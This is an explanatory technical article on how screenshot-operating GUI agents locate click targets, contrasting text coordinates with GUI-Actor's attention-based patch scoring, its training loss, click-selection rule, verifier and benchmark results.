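# GUI agents that click by selecting screen patches through attention

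## How a model turns a screenshot into a click

A GUI agent is a program that operates a computer or phone through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people use. It receives an instruction and a screenshot and responds with mouse clicks, taps and keystrokes. Early agents used structured descriptions of the screen, such as a web page's HTML, but these are often noisy or missing, so most recent agents work from the screenshot alone. They run on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. To follow an instruction such as "open settings", the agent has to find the place on the screenshot that the instruction refers to, a task called GUI grounding.

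Most GUI agents write the position of a click as text, digit by digit. A family of models introduced since 2025 instead scores every small square of the screenshot against a special token and clicks where the score is highest. The scores form a heat map over the screen, which is the model's output. Researchers have long used similar heat maps to explain what neural networks do, so this output seems to double as an explanation of the click. Whether it does depends on how the two designs work.

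### From pixels to hidden states

The model first cuts the screenshot into a grid. *MolmoPoint Better Pointing for VLMs with Grounding Tokens* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. A vision encoder, the part of the network that processes images, handles squares of 14 by 14 pixels. The model then pools each block of four squares into one patch of 28 by 28 pixels, the unit that the rest of the model uses. In Alibaba's Qwen models, which underlie many GUI agents, a small two-layer network does the pooling. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it compresses each 2-by-2 block of encoder features into a single vector of the size that the language model uses.

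A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels does not divide evenly by 28, so the model resizes it slightly, to 1932 by 1092. That gives 69 columns and 39 rows, or 2,691 patches. In the Qwen models from Qwen2-VL onwards, a larger screenshot gives more patches (*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026). Dividing a pixel's coordinates by 28 and dropping the remainders gives the patch that contains it. *PatchCue* (2026) uses this kind of patch grid to refer to image regions.

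The language model then receives the patch vectors and the instruction as one sequence, with the patches first. The instruction is split into text tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. The sequence passes through dozens of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position with information from other positions. The vector for a token or patch at a given layer is called its hidden state. In the usual design, a position can receive information only from earlier positions, so if the screenshot comes first, the hidden states of its patches contain nothing about the instruction. Models therefore compute the click at a token placed after both, where information from the screenshot and the instruction is available.

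### Writing the position as text

In coordinate generation the click is a piece of text like any other. Qianhui Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Actor*, give this example:

`pyautogui.click(x=0.123, y=0.234)`

Pyautogui is a Python library that controls the mouse, and the two numbers are fractions of the screen's width and height. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, they mark a point about 236 pixels from the left and 253 from the top, in the ninth column and tenth row of the patch grid.

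The model produces the command one token at a time. After "x=0." it turns the latest hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Choosing "1" confines the click to a vertical strip 192 pixels wide. Choosing "2" next narrows the strip to about 19 pixels, and then "3" narrows it to about two. The model then repeats the process for y. It never computes a score for each place on the screen.

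Models write click coordinates in different formats. The model in *OS-ATLAS* (Zhiyong Wu and colleagues, 2024) writes a pair such as 101, 872 on a scale from 0 to 1000. According to *CutVerse* (2026), Qwen3-VL can write a JSON object with positions on a grid from 0 to 999, and the software around the model converts each number to pixels by multiplying it by the screen's width or height and dividing by 999.

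Some models add about 1,000 location-bin tokens to the vocabulary, one for each position along an axis, so that a single token gives a whole coordinate without spelling it out in digits. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hi-Token* that the tokens for 323 and 324 are unrelated, so the model has to learn each from its own examples. They propose a hierarchical vocabulary of 60 tokens, each combining an axis, a decimal place and a digit. For a horizontal position of 478, the first token selects the range 400–499, the second narrows it to 470–479 and the third gives 478.

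Zhu and colleagues trained the same three-billion-parameter Qwen model with each scheme and tested it on RefCOCO, where the task is to draw a box round an object in a photograph. With location-bin tokens, even after extra tuning, 26.3% of the boxes had an overlap of at least 95% with the true box, compared with 31.7% with hierarchical tokens. They ran no tests on screenshots, and a model using hierarchical tokens still writes a position as a string of output tokens.

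### The case against coordinates

Qianhui Wu and colleagues made three complaints about coordinate generation when they introduced GUI-Actor, and later papers repeat parts of their argument.

One criticism of generating coordinates as text is that the model has to learn the link between digits and image from examples alone, such as that a gear icon in a certain patch goes with the characters "0.123". This is said to make training inefficient and require a lot of data. The language model does receive information about where each patch is, because the Qwen models encode every patch's horizontal and vertical position, but coordinate generation lacks a training signal that acts directly on the choice of patch.

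The training labels cause a separate problem. A click anywhere on a button works, but the training example contains only one point, and the training loss penalises every other point on the button. Wang and Huang (2026) add in *Seg2Click* that a click just past the button's edge may activate a different control, and single-point training does not mark that edge. The loss also measures distance poorly. Zhu and colleagues note that small and large coordinate errors can incur similar penalties if both miss the target token.

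Having the model write out the corners of the whole button instead of a single point does not obviously help. Qianhui Wu and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter coordinate model both ways. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a hard test of clicking in professional software, it scored 13.8% with boxes and 15.6% with points.

The remaining criticism of coordinates is that they specify pixels, while the model's visual features describe patches. Changing the last digit of "0.123" by one moves the click by two pixels, but the model has to work out such differences from vectors that each summarise a square 28 pixels wide.

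This complaint applies at least as well to patch scoring, which cannot separate two positions inside the same patch. Wang and Huang object to GUI-Actor because a single patch may contain part of the target, part of a neighbouring control and some background, yet gets only one score. Their own method scores every pixel. On a model with 0.8 billion parameters, it produced 24 more correct clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro than text coordinates did, and 77 more than their reproduction of GUI-Actor. Text coordinates therefore beat patch scoring by 53 clicks out of 1,581, a little over three percentage points. This evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and a competitor's reproduction of GUI-Actor. Still, the arguments against coordinates do not by themselves show which method clicks more accurately.

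### Attention that mixes and attention that points

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, moves information between positions. It uses three kinds of vector, all computed from hidden states. The position that receives information supplies a query, $q$. Every position that might send information supplies a key, $k_i$, for comparison with the query, and a value, $v_i$, which is the content it can pass on. The score of position $i$ measures how well its key matches the query:

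$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights are all positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Ordinary attention, or mixing attention, takes one more step. The model uses the weights to average the vectors of other positions, $\sum_i a_i v_i$, and passes the result to later layers. A large model does this many times in every layer, and training supplies no correct answer for any of the weights. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2020) observe in *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* that such weights are usually neither right nor wrong, since they only feed a later prediction. Researchers have long disputed whether the weights nonetheless explain that prediction.

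Pointing attention leaves out the average. It goes back to Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, who wanted a network to solve geometric problems such as finding the convex hull of a set of points, the outline that a rubber band stretched round them would make. The answer to such a problem is a selection from the input, so the number of possible outputs changes with every example, and a network with a fixed list of outputs cannot handle that. They had tried a network with mixing attention, and when they inspected its weights they found them already concentrated on the correct input points. So they made the weights the output. With $e_j$ for the encoding of input $j$ and $d_i$ for the state of the network at step $i$, their model computes

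$$u^i_j = v^\top \tanh(W_1 e_j + W_2 d_i), \qquad p(\text{choose } j) = \text{softmax}(u^i)_j$$

where $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned. (Here $v$ is part of the scoring formula; pointing needs no value vectors.)

When finding the convex hull of 50 points, the network without attention got 1.9% of the answers exactly right, the one with mixing attention got 38.9%, and the pointer network got 72.6%. Vinyals and colleagues also considered having the network output coordinates directly, but rejected the idea because its answers would not be restricted to the input points.

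Pointing attention is a classifier that chooses among the positions in its input instead of fixed labels such as "cat" and "dog". As Brody and colleagues explain, training compares each choice with a reference label, so the position with the most weight is either correct or incorrect. The design suits screenshots because the number of patches varies with the screen. In a GUI model, the query comes from the hidden state of a special token and the keys come from the patches. A small set of added layers, called the action head, scores the patches, and softmax turns the scores into the patch distribution.

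### How the benchmarks score a click

Researchers compare these models mainly on ScreenSpot-v2, ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G. In all three, annotators draw a box around each target, and a prediction counts as correct if the click point falls inside it.

ScreenSpot-v2 has 1,272 instructions for phones, desktops and web pages. Zhiyong Wu and colleagues made it by revising 144 questions in the original ScreenSpot to fix misspelled instructions, misplaced boxes and cases where the benchmark accepted only one of several valid answers. ScreenSpot-v2 no longer separates good models well, and *GroundAnything* (2026) reports a score of 95.6%.

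For *ScreenSpot-Pro*, a harder benchmark than ScreenSpot, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) asked people with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD to record real tasks on high-resolution screens. They collected 1,581 instructions across 23 applications, each with its own screenshot. The average target takes up 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. Targets this small are difficult for any model that works in patches. Zhiyong Wu and colleagues, for example, limit images to the equivalent of 1024 by 1024 pixels for their larger model. At that size, the average target covers about 730 pixels, less than a single 784-pixel patch. The best model in the original tests scored 18.9%, but scores have risen quickly since. *MHVF* (2026) collects results as high as 87.9%, which GPT-5.5 achieved with a procedure that crops the screenshot in stages.

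*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents OSWorld-G, a set of 564 examples annotated on screenshots taken while agents worked on desktop tasks. Some require fine control, such as placing the cursor between two characters. Another 54 are impossible, such as opening Firefox when its icon is not on the screen. Almost none of the models tested ever refused. Such cases are inherently difficult for a patch distribution, because its values sum to one even when the target is absent, and some patch always has the highest value.

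Point-in-box scoring also uses only the final point from the attention map. A model that puts 90% of its patch distribution on the winning patch gets the same score as one that puts 5% there. Benchmark accuracy is therefore poor evidence of whether the map explains the click or whether its values can be read as probabilities.

### Faithful, plausible and calibrated

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of the explanation or on correct answers provided by people, because a faithful explanation matters as much for a wrong prediction as for a right one.

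An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. A heat map that highlights the gear icon for "open settings" would convince most people, even if the model had chosen the spot only because settings icons tend to sit in that corner.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. For example, about 80% of the clicks to which it assigns 80% confidence should land in the right box.

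As an explanation, a patch distribution has one clear advantage over mixing attention because the model takes the click from it by a fixed rule. However, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Their example is attention, which researchers had credited with this property before later work cast doubt on it. A patch distribution is also like a classifier's output, which gives the choice without the reasons for it. Whatever in the screenshot and the instruction led to the click has already shaped the hidden states from which the action head computes its query and keys. It therefore remains an open question whether the patch distribution explains the click or only locates the target accurately.

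## GUI-Actor: a special token scores every patch

A team from Microsoft Research, Nanjing University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released GUI-Actor in June 2025. It applies pointing attention to screenshots, using a special token instead of written coordinates. The team added an action head to a pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone, which was first Qwen2-VL and later Qwen2.5-VL.

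### A token in place of the coordinates

GUI-Actor still writes an action such as "click" as text, token by token, but where a coordinate model writes "x=0.123, y=0.234", it writes an opening marker, the ACTOR token and a closing marker. The ACTOR token is a placeholder where the backbone computes a hidden state from the screenshot, the instruction and the command so far. The action head uses that hidden state to score the patches.

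Existing training data for GUI models contains coordinates, so the team had to convert it. In a copy of the released code that accompanies a public demo, *gui_actor/dataset.py* replaces any coordinates in an action with the three tokens. A drag has a start and an end, so it gets two ACTOR tokens, each with its own map.

At test time, the software can either let the model write the whole command or give it a finished click command to process. The sample script in the *GUI-Actor* README supplies the command, so the network produces the map in one pass, without generating digits one at a time. The drawback is that the model can't decline to click, so the script returns a point even if the target is not on the screen.

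### How the action head computes a score

The head takes as input the ACTOR token's hidden state $h$ at the backbone's last layer and the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_M$ for the $M$ patches. In *gui_actor/modeling.py*, these vectors come straight from the vision encoder, before the first layer of the language model. A disabled line in the same file would have used the patches' last-layer hidden states instead.

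The patch vectors first pass through a self-attention layer, in which every patch can receive information from every other patch:

$$\tilde{V} = \text{LayerNorm}\big(V + \text{SelfAttention}(V)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the list of all patch vectors. The layer uses ordinary mixing attention and adds its output to the original vectors, and LayerNorm then rescales each result to a standard range. This can help with a wide button, for example, where one patch shows the label and the next shows only plain background. After the layer, the blank patch's vector can contain information about the label.

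Two small networks then convert the token and the patches into vectors that the head can compare:

$$q = \text{MLP}_T(h), \qquad k_i = \text{MLP}_V(\tilde{v}_i)$$

Each MLP (multilayer perceptron) here consists of a linear layer, a function that damps negative numbers, and another linear layer. The head needs separate MLPs for $h$ and the patch vectors because $h$ is an output of the language model and the patch vectors are inputs to it, so matching content may not have similar vectors in the two. Training adjusts both MLPs until the query for an instruction resembles the keys of the right patches.

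The last step is pointing attention, with the same scaled dot product and softmax as before:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_i = \text{softmax}(s)_i$$

The values $a_1, \dots, a_M$ are the patch distribution. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the vectors have length $d = 3{,}584$. The head contains eight $d \times d$ weight matrices, four in the self-attention layer and four in the two MLPs. Together they hold 102.8 million weights, which agrees with the 103 million parameters that Qianhui Wu and colleagues report.

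The head takes the patch vectors from before the language model, so the keys don't depend on the instruction. On the same screenshot, "open settings" and "close this window" produce different maps only because their queries differ. The single vector $h$ must therefore hold everything the instruction contributes to the choice of patch, and it works as a description of the wanted element.

The head also adds no information about where each patch lies. To pick the left of two identical buttons, it has to rely on whatever the vision encoder has captured about each patch's position and surroundings. The language model processes position explicitly, but that can affect the map only through the query.

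### Turning a box into patch labels

Training needs a correct answer for every patch. The data sets supply a box around each target, and the code gives the label 1 to any patch that overlaps the box and 0 to the rest. Dividing the labels by their sum turns them into a target distribution:

$$p_i = \frac{y_i}{\sum_j y_j + \epsilon}$$

where $y_i$ is the label of patch $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A button that touches eight patches has a target value of one eighth on each. Qianhui Wu and colleagues call this multi-patch supervision, and it answers their complaint that single-point training penalises clicks elsewhere on the right button.

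The labels are coarse, however, because a patch that the box overlaps by one pixel gets the same value as a patch that the box fills. If a 16-by-16-pixel icon sits where four patches meet, each patch gets a target value of one quarter, although the icon covers only 8% of their combined area. Wang and Huang's objection that one patch can mix the target with its neighbours therefore applies to the training labels as well as the output.

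The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{a_i}$$

Patches outside the box have $p_i = 0$, so their terms in the sum are zero. They still affect the sum indirectly, because the values of $a$ must add up to one and any weight on these patches leaves less for the patches inside the box.

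A strip of six patches shows the calculation. The target covers the third and fourth.

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $s_i$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| $e^{s_i}$ | 1.00 | 2.72 | 20.09 | 20.09 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Patch distribution $a_i$ | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Target $p_i$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The exponentials sum to 47.6, so each target patch gets $20.09 / 47.6 = 0.42$. The two target patches each contribute $0.5 \log(0.5/0.42)$ to the loss, which totals about 0.17.

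Training then changes each score in proportion to the slope of the loss, $a_i - p_i$. The scores of the third and fourth patches go up because their attention weight of 0.42 is below the target of 0.5, and the other four scores go down. The loss acts directly on the choice of patch, a training signal that coordinate generation lacks.

The loss also penalises unevenness within the target. Suppose the scores are 0, 1, 4, 2, 1, 0. The third patch now gets 0.79 and the fourth 0.11, so the region mass (the total on the target) rises from 0.84 to 0.89. Both maps lead to a correct click, but the loss rises from 0.17 to 0.55 because the weight is spread less evenly over the box. A perfect map has a low peak when the target is large, so peak height is not a direct measure of confidence.

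The model learns to write the rest of the command at the same time. By default, the code adds the usual loss for predicting text tokens to the KL loss, with equal weight.

### From the map to a pixel

A mouse needs a single point, and the patch distribution does not supply one directly. In the released code, *gui_actor/inference.py* derives it in these steps:

1. Find the highest value in the map and keep every patch above 30% of it.
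2. Join kept patches that share an edge into regions.
3. Give each region the average value of its patches.
4. Choose the region with the highest average.
5. Click at the average position of its patch centres, weighted by their values.

In the six-patch example the threshold is 0.13, so only the third and fourth patches remain. They form one region, and the click falls on the border between them. The weighting in the last step allows clicks between patch centres, but a single-patch region always produces a click at that patch's centre.

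In an example from the README, the instruction is "close this window", and the target box runs from 0.948 to 0.994 of the screen's width and from 0.144 to 0.207 of its height. GUI-Actor clicked at 0.971 and 0.155, which is almost exactly in the middle of the box horizontally but only a sixth of the way down from its top edge. The click still counts as correct.

Scoring regions by their average patch weight favours small targets. Suppose a map spreads 80% of its weight evenly over a button that covers 20 patches and 20% evenly over an icon that covers two. Each button patch has a weight of 0.04 and each icon patch 0.10. All of them pass the threshold of 0.03, and the code clicks the icon, even though the button has four times the total weight. Training pushes the model to spread weight evenly across a target, so large targets will tend to have low averages.

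The code can pass over the highest-scoring patch because it compares regions by their average. If a patch with a value of 0.20 has two neighbours at 0.08, their average is 0.12, and the code chooses an isolated patch at 0.15 instead. Such conflicts may be rare, since many maps have one clear peak. But the click depends on the scoring rule as well as the map, and summing the values in each region would sometimes give a different click.

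The heat maps that Qianhui Wu and colleagues publish show where the model points, but not how much weight it places there. Their plotting code rescales every map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then smoothly resizes the result to match the screenshot. A map that peaks at 0.05 therefore looks as red at its hottest point as one that peaks at 0.9. In the four examples they show, the highlighted areas largely overlap with the correct boxes.

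The same procedure also returns the runner-up regions, and GUI-Actor has an optional second model, the verifier, that chooses among them. The results below are for GUI-Actor without the verifier.

### Training and results

GUI-Actor's training set contains about one million screenshots with 9.6 million labelled elements. About 85% of the screenshots are web pages, and most of the others come from Android phones. Wave-UI, a mixed collection of 7,000 screenshots, is the only source that could include desktop programs, and the team removed its overlaps with the test sets. ScreenSpot-Pro therefore tests how well the model handles screens unlike those in its training set.

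Training begins with a warm-up stage for the new action head, which starts from random weights, and then fine-tunes the whole model. The warm-up stage and the new head may not be necessary, since the later *GUI‑AIMA* (2025) describes a model that learns to point from 101,000 screenshots in a single stage, without extra modules.

The table gives the README's accuracy figures in per cent. UI-TARS, UGround, Aguvis and Jedi are GUI models that write coordinates as text. Xie and colleagues developed Jedi alongside their OSWorld-G benchmark.

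| Model | Backbone | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguvis-7B | Qwen2-VL | 86.0 | 22.9 |
| UGround-V1-7B | Qwen2-VL | 87.6 | 31.1 |
| UI-TARS-7B | Qwen2-VL | 91.6 | 35.7 |
| UI-TARS-72B | Qwen2-VL | 90.3 | 38.1 |
| GUI-Actor-2B | Qwen2-VL | 88.6 | 36.7 |
| GUI-Actor-7B | Qwen2-VL | 89.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8 | 27.6 |
| Jedi-7B | Qwen2.5-VL | 91.7 | 39.5 |
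| GUI-Actor-3B | Qwen2.5-VL | 91.0 | 42.2 |
| GUI-Actor-7B | Qwen2.5-VL | 92.1 | 44.6 |

*GUI-Actor* emphasizes in its abstract that GUI-Actor-7B scores higher on ScreenSpot-Pro than UI-TARS-72B, which has about ten times as many parameters. The 2B GUI-Actor also beats the 7B UI-TARS on that benchmark by one point.

On ScreenSpot-v2, however, UI-TARS-7B leads with 91.6%, while GUI-Actor-7B, on the same backbone, gets 89.5%. GUI-Actor's advantage therefore appears on large, unfamiliar screens but not on ordinary ones. This fits the paper's claim that patch scoring generalises better to new resolutions and layouts. A plausible reason is that the head compares the query with each patch in the same way however many patches there are, whereas a coordinate model has to turn what it sees into the right fractions of a larger screen. But these models also differ in their training data, so the table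 cannot show that the output method is the cause.

These were strong results in 2025, but newer models have since scored higher. *V2P* (2026), a later attention-based system, reaches 52.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro. In November 2026, Tian, Dong and colleagues ran many GUI models on their own machines for *PixelOne* and found two tied at 72.0%. One was UI-Venus-2-9B, which writes coordinates as text, and the other was their own PixelOne-Pro, which selects a patch, then uses a second small head to select a pixel within it.

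They also tested Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model with no additional GUI training. It wrote its coordinates as text and scored 55.0%, ten points more than the best GUI-Actor result in the table, despite having fewer parameters. Better backbones have thus made coordinate generation far more accurate than it was when GUI-Actor surpassed it in 2025.

### How much the action head adds

Qianhui Wu and colleagues retrained Aguvis-7B, a coordinate model with the same backbone as GUI-Actor, on GUI-Actor's data to isolate the effect of the output method. They trained it with both points and boxes. GUI-Actor scored 40.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 25 points above Aguvis-7B's better score of 15.6% with points.

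The box version of the coordinate model tests whether GUI-Actor's gain comes from the extra information in its training data, since GUI-Actor learns from whole boxes and most coordinate models learn from single points. The coordinate model did no better with boxes, so the gain seems to come from a loss that applies the box directly to the patches.

The size of the gap is harder to accept, because the retrained baseline is surprisingly weak. The published Aguvis-7B scored 22.9%, so retraining it on GUI-Actor's data lowered its score by seven points. UGround-V1-7B is an especially informative comparison because it is also a coordinate model on Qwen2-VL, and 8 million of GUI-Actor's 9.6 million training elements come from Web-Hybrid, a data set from the UGround project. It scored 31.1%, which reduces GUI-Actor's lead to 9.6 points. UI-TARS-7B trails GUI-Actor by only five points, although its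 developers used more training data.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the output method. UGround and UI-TARS also differ from GUI-Actor in their training procedures. The retrained Aguvis is the only model in the group with matched data, but training settings that suit a new action head may not suit a model that has to learn coordinates digit by digit, and a coordinate model may need more training to reach its best score.

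A lead of five to ten points over good coordinate models of the same size is therefore easier to defend than a lead of 25. Even the smaller lead may depend on the setup, since text coordinates scored about three points higher than patch scoring in Wang and Huang's small-model reproduction.

### Training only the head

In another experiment, the team froze the seven-billion-parameter model's backbone and trained only its action head, which has 103 million parameters. This version scored 22.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the same as the published Aguvis-7B and seven points above the retrained one. The team describes its performance with the verifier as comparable to that of earlier leading models, and concludes that the action head can give a vision-language model effective grounding without compromising its general abilities.

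The backbone's weights do not change, so it keeps its general abilities and answers other questions as before. This could be useful to a developer who wants one model for both conversation and clicking.

The result also suggests that the backbone already represents much of what grounding requires. The instruction affects the map only through $h$, so the head can tell instructions apart only if the frozen model encodes some description of the target in the hidden state at the end of the click command.

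That conclusion has limits. Fine-tuning the backbone as well as the head raises the score from 22.9% to 40.7%, so nearly 18 points depend on changing what the backbone computes. The head's self-attention layer, which holds half of the head's parameters, can also combine information across the whole screenshot and learn features that the vision encoder did not provide. Some of the 22.9% may therefore reflect what the head learned from a large set of labelled elements. Testing a head without that layer would better show how much the frozen backbone contributes.

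### Targets smaller than a patch

Qianhui Wu and colleagues acknowledge that GUI-Actor has trouble with very small elements, such as icons under about 10 by 10 pixels. An icon of that size fills 13% of a patch, and the patch's vector may not represent it well. They expect the problem to be worst in high-precision software, such as computer-aided design. They suggest using a vision encoder that captures finer detail or adding a step that predicts an offset within the patch.

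The rule for turning the map into a click creates a second difficulty at about the same size. Suppose the map is perfect, with equal weight on every patch that the icon touches and none elsewhere. If the icon lies across the border between two patches, the code clicks on the border, which is inside the icon. If the icon lies within one patch, the code clicks the centre of the patch, and a small icon may not reach that far. For a square icon $w$ pixels wide in a random position, with $w$ below 14, the click lands inside with probability

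$$\left(\frac{2w}{28}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{w}{14}\right)^2$$

A perfect map produces a correct click 51% of the time for an icon 10 pixels wide and 25% of the time for one 7 pixels wide. It always produces a correct click for icons at least 14 pixels wide, which is half the width of a patch. These widths are measured after the model resizes the screenshot, so a 20-pixel icon counts as 10 pixels wide if the model shrinks the screenshot by half.

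After selecting a patch, PixelOne chooses a pixel within it, the kind of step GUI-Actor's team proposed. Its results indicate how much precision within the patch matters. In one test by Tian and colleagues on ScreenSpot-Pro, a version of their larger model chose a patch containing part of the target in 1,075 of 1,581 cases. In 185 of those 1,075, about one in six, it then clicked a pixel outside the target.

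## GUI-Actor's verifier: when the map only proposes

A patch distribution gives every patch a value, so one pass through the network can yield several places to click. If two icons on a toolbar look alike, both may get high values in GUI-Actor's map. GUI-Actor normally clicks the top-ranked region, but the code in *gui_actor/inference.py* returns up to five regions, each with its own click point. The optional verifier examines candidates from the map and picks one.

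### Several candidates from one pass

The GUI-Actor paper measures the value of the extra candidates with Hit@k, the share of instructions for which at least one of the top k candidates falls inside the correct box. Hit@1 is ordinary accuracy. For GUI-Actor-7B, built on Qwen2-VL, Hit@1 is 40.7% and Hit@3 is 45.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro. On ScreenSpot-v2, they are 89.5% and 92.3%.

A coordinate model normally gives one answer per run, so the team ran each retrained Aguvis model three times with random sampling. This raised ScreenSpot-Pro scores only slightly, from 15.6% to 16.3% for the model trained on points and from 13.8% to 14.6% for the one trained on boxes. Most of the repeated answers were nearly identical, such as (0.898, 0.667) and (0.899, 0.666), which are about two pixels apart on a 1920-by-1080 screen. GUI-Actor's candidates cannot duplicate each other in this way because each patch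 belongs to only one region.

A patch distribution is a convenient source of alternative candidates, but coordinate models can also produce varied candidates if the prompt asks for them. In *Measure Twice, Click Once*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B list up to five positions in a single answer and then rank them. On ScreenSpot-Pro, at least one position was correct for 41.2% of the instructions, but the model's top choice was correct for only 29.3%.

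### Two valid places, one accepted answer

Qianhui Wu and colleagues use the instruction "check shopping cart" to illustrate multiple candidates. The screenshot has a cart icon at the top right and clickable "shopping cart" text in the centre. GUI-Actor's map highlights both, but the benchmark counts only the icon as correct. A model that ranks the text first therefore fails at Hit@1 and passes at Hit@3, even though its first click would have worked.

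Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, measured how often a click outside the annotated box still has the same effect as a click on the target. They ran the clicks of three strong grounding models on two live web applications and compared each result with that of clicking the target. About one in five clicks outside the box had the same effect on Gitea, a code-hosting site, and about one in three did on Oscar, an online shop. The share was highest where the page offered several routes to the same action. On 193 such Gitea items, the models scored between 28.5% and 35.2% by the box rule, but at least 90.7% of their clicks did what the instruction asked.

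ScreenSpot-v2 contains only still images, so Yuan and colleagues judged a sample of rejected clicks by eye. Overall, 6.4% would have worked, but the rate was 14.4% on web pages and only about 1% on phones and desktops. If GUI-Actor-7B's errors are similar, about 0.7 percentage points of its 10.5% error rate on ScreenSpot-v2 come from clicks that would have worked. Such clicks could account for at most a quarter of its 2.8-point rise from Hit@1 to Hit@3, so most of the rise would come from cases where the map ranked a wrong place above the right one.

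### A model that answers True or False

The verifier is a vision-language model with two billion parameters. According to the model card for Microsoft's *GUI-Actor-Verifier-2B*, its developers built it from UI-TARS-2B-SFT, a small model from the UI-TARS family. The software draws a hollow red circle at a candidate point on the screenshot. The verifier then receives the marked image, the instruction and a question asking whether the circle is in the intended position, and it answers True or False. The candidate's score is

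$$s = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

where each $P$ is the probability that the verifier gives to that word. Probabilities of 0.72 for True and 0.18 for False, for example, give a score of 0.8.

The circle can hide part of a small target. In Microsoft's sample code, the circle's size depends on the height of the image. On a screenshot 1,080 pixels high, it is 22 pixels across with a line six pixels thick, which leaves an opening about 10 pixels wide.

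The team made 730,000 training examples from the OS-ATLAS data, half of them True and half False. In a True example, the circle is at the centre of the correct box. In a False example, it is either at the centre of another element's box or at a random point outside the correct one. About 236,000 of the examples show desktop screens (mostly Windows), which are almost absent from GUI-Actor's own training data.

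These False examples are probably easier than the candidates the verifier judges in practice. Wang, Li and colleagues found that general-purpose models easily rejected random points but had trouble with points proposed by a grounding model, which tend to lie near the target or on another plausible element. *ConClick* (2026) reports that most wrong clicks hit other elements and that different models repeatedly choose the same ones. An element picked at random will seldom be one of these. The verifier may also share some of GUI-Actor's weaknesses, since UI-TARS-2B has a Qwen2-VL backbone too.

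Like the benchmark, the training labels can also wrongly mark an element as incorrect when it does the same thing as the target. If the correct box surrounds the cart icon and the False example happens to mark the "shopping cart" text, the verifier is trained to reject a click that would work.

### From shortlist to click

At test time, the software takes up to 20 of the highest-scoring patches and drops any whose value is below 20% of the map's maximum. The centre of each remaining patch becomes a candidate click point. A small icon can lie across the border between two patches, so the software also groups neighbouring patches into clusters and adds one candidate per cluster, at the average of the patch centres weighted by their verifier scores. If two neighbouring patches score 0.6 and 0.3, the new candidate lies a third of the way from the higher-scoring centre to the other.

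The software crops a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel square around each candidate point, and the verifier scores each crop. The agent clicks the candidate with the highest score.

The search stops early if a candidate scores above a threshold, which is 0.95 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.8 on ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-v2. Suppose the software checks the map's top candidate first and it scores 0.85, while the second candidate would score 0.97. With a threshold of 0.8, the software clicks the first candidate without testing the second. With a threshold of 0.95, it tests both and clicks the second. Qianhui Wu and colleagues recommend a low threshold where the grounding model is accurate and a high one where it is less reliable, but a developer may not know how reliable the model is on an unfamiliar program.

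GUI-Actor's procedure returns the best-scoring candidate even if the verifier gives every candidate a low score. *AdaGround* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) showed with Qwen3-VL that a similar score can help a model decline to click. The grounding model checked its own clicks, each marked with a red circle, and judged whether anything on the screen could carry out the instruction. Each check produced a score, and the system refused if the average of the two was low. The eight-billion-parameter model refused 27.8% of the 54 impossible instructions in OSWorld-G this way, compared with none when it answered in a single pass.

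### What the verifier adds

The table shows ScreenSpot-Pro results, in per cent, for models built on Qwen2-VL. In the frozen versions, the team trained only the action head and the new special tokens.

| Model | Map alone (Hit@1) | Hit@3 | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor-2B | 36.7 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| GUI-Actor-7B | 40.7 | 45.4 | 44.2 |
| GUI-Actor-2B, frozen backbone | 25.4 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
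| GUI-Actor-7B, frozen backbone | 22.9 | 32.3 | 35.8 |

The verifier adds 3.5 points to the fully trained 7B model and 12.9 to the frozen one. On ScreenSpot-v2, where there are fewer errors to correct, the fully trained model gains only 1.4 points, from 89.5% to 90.9%.

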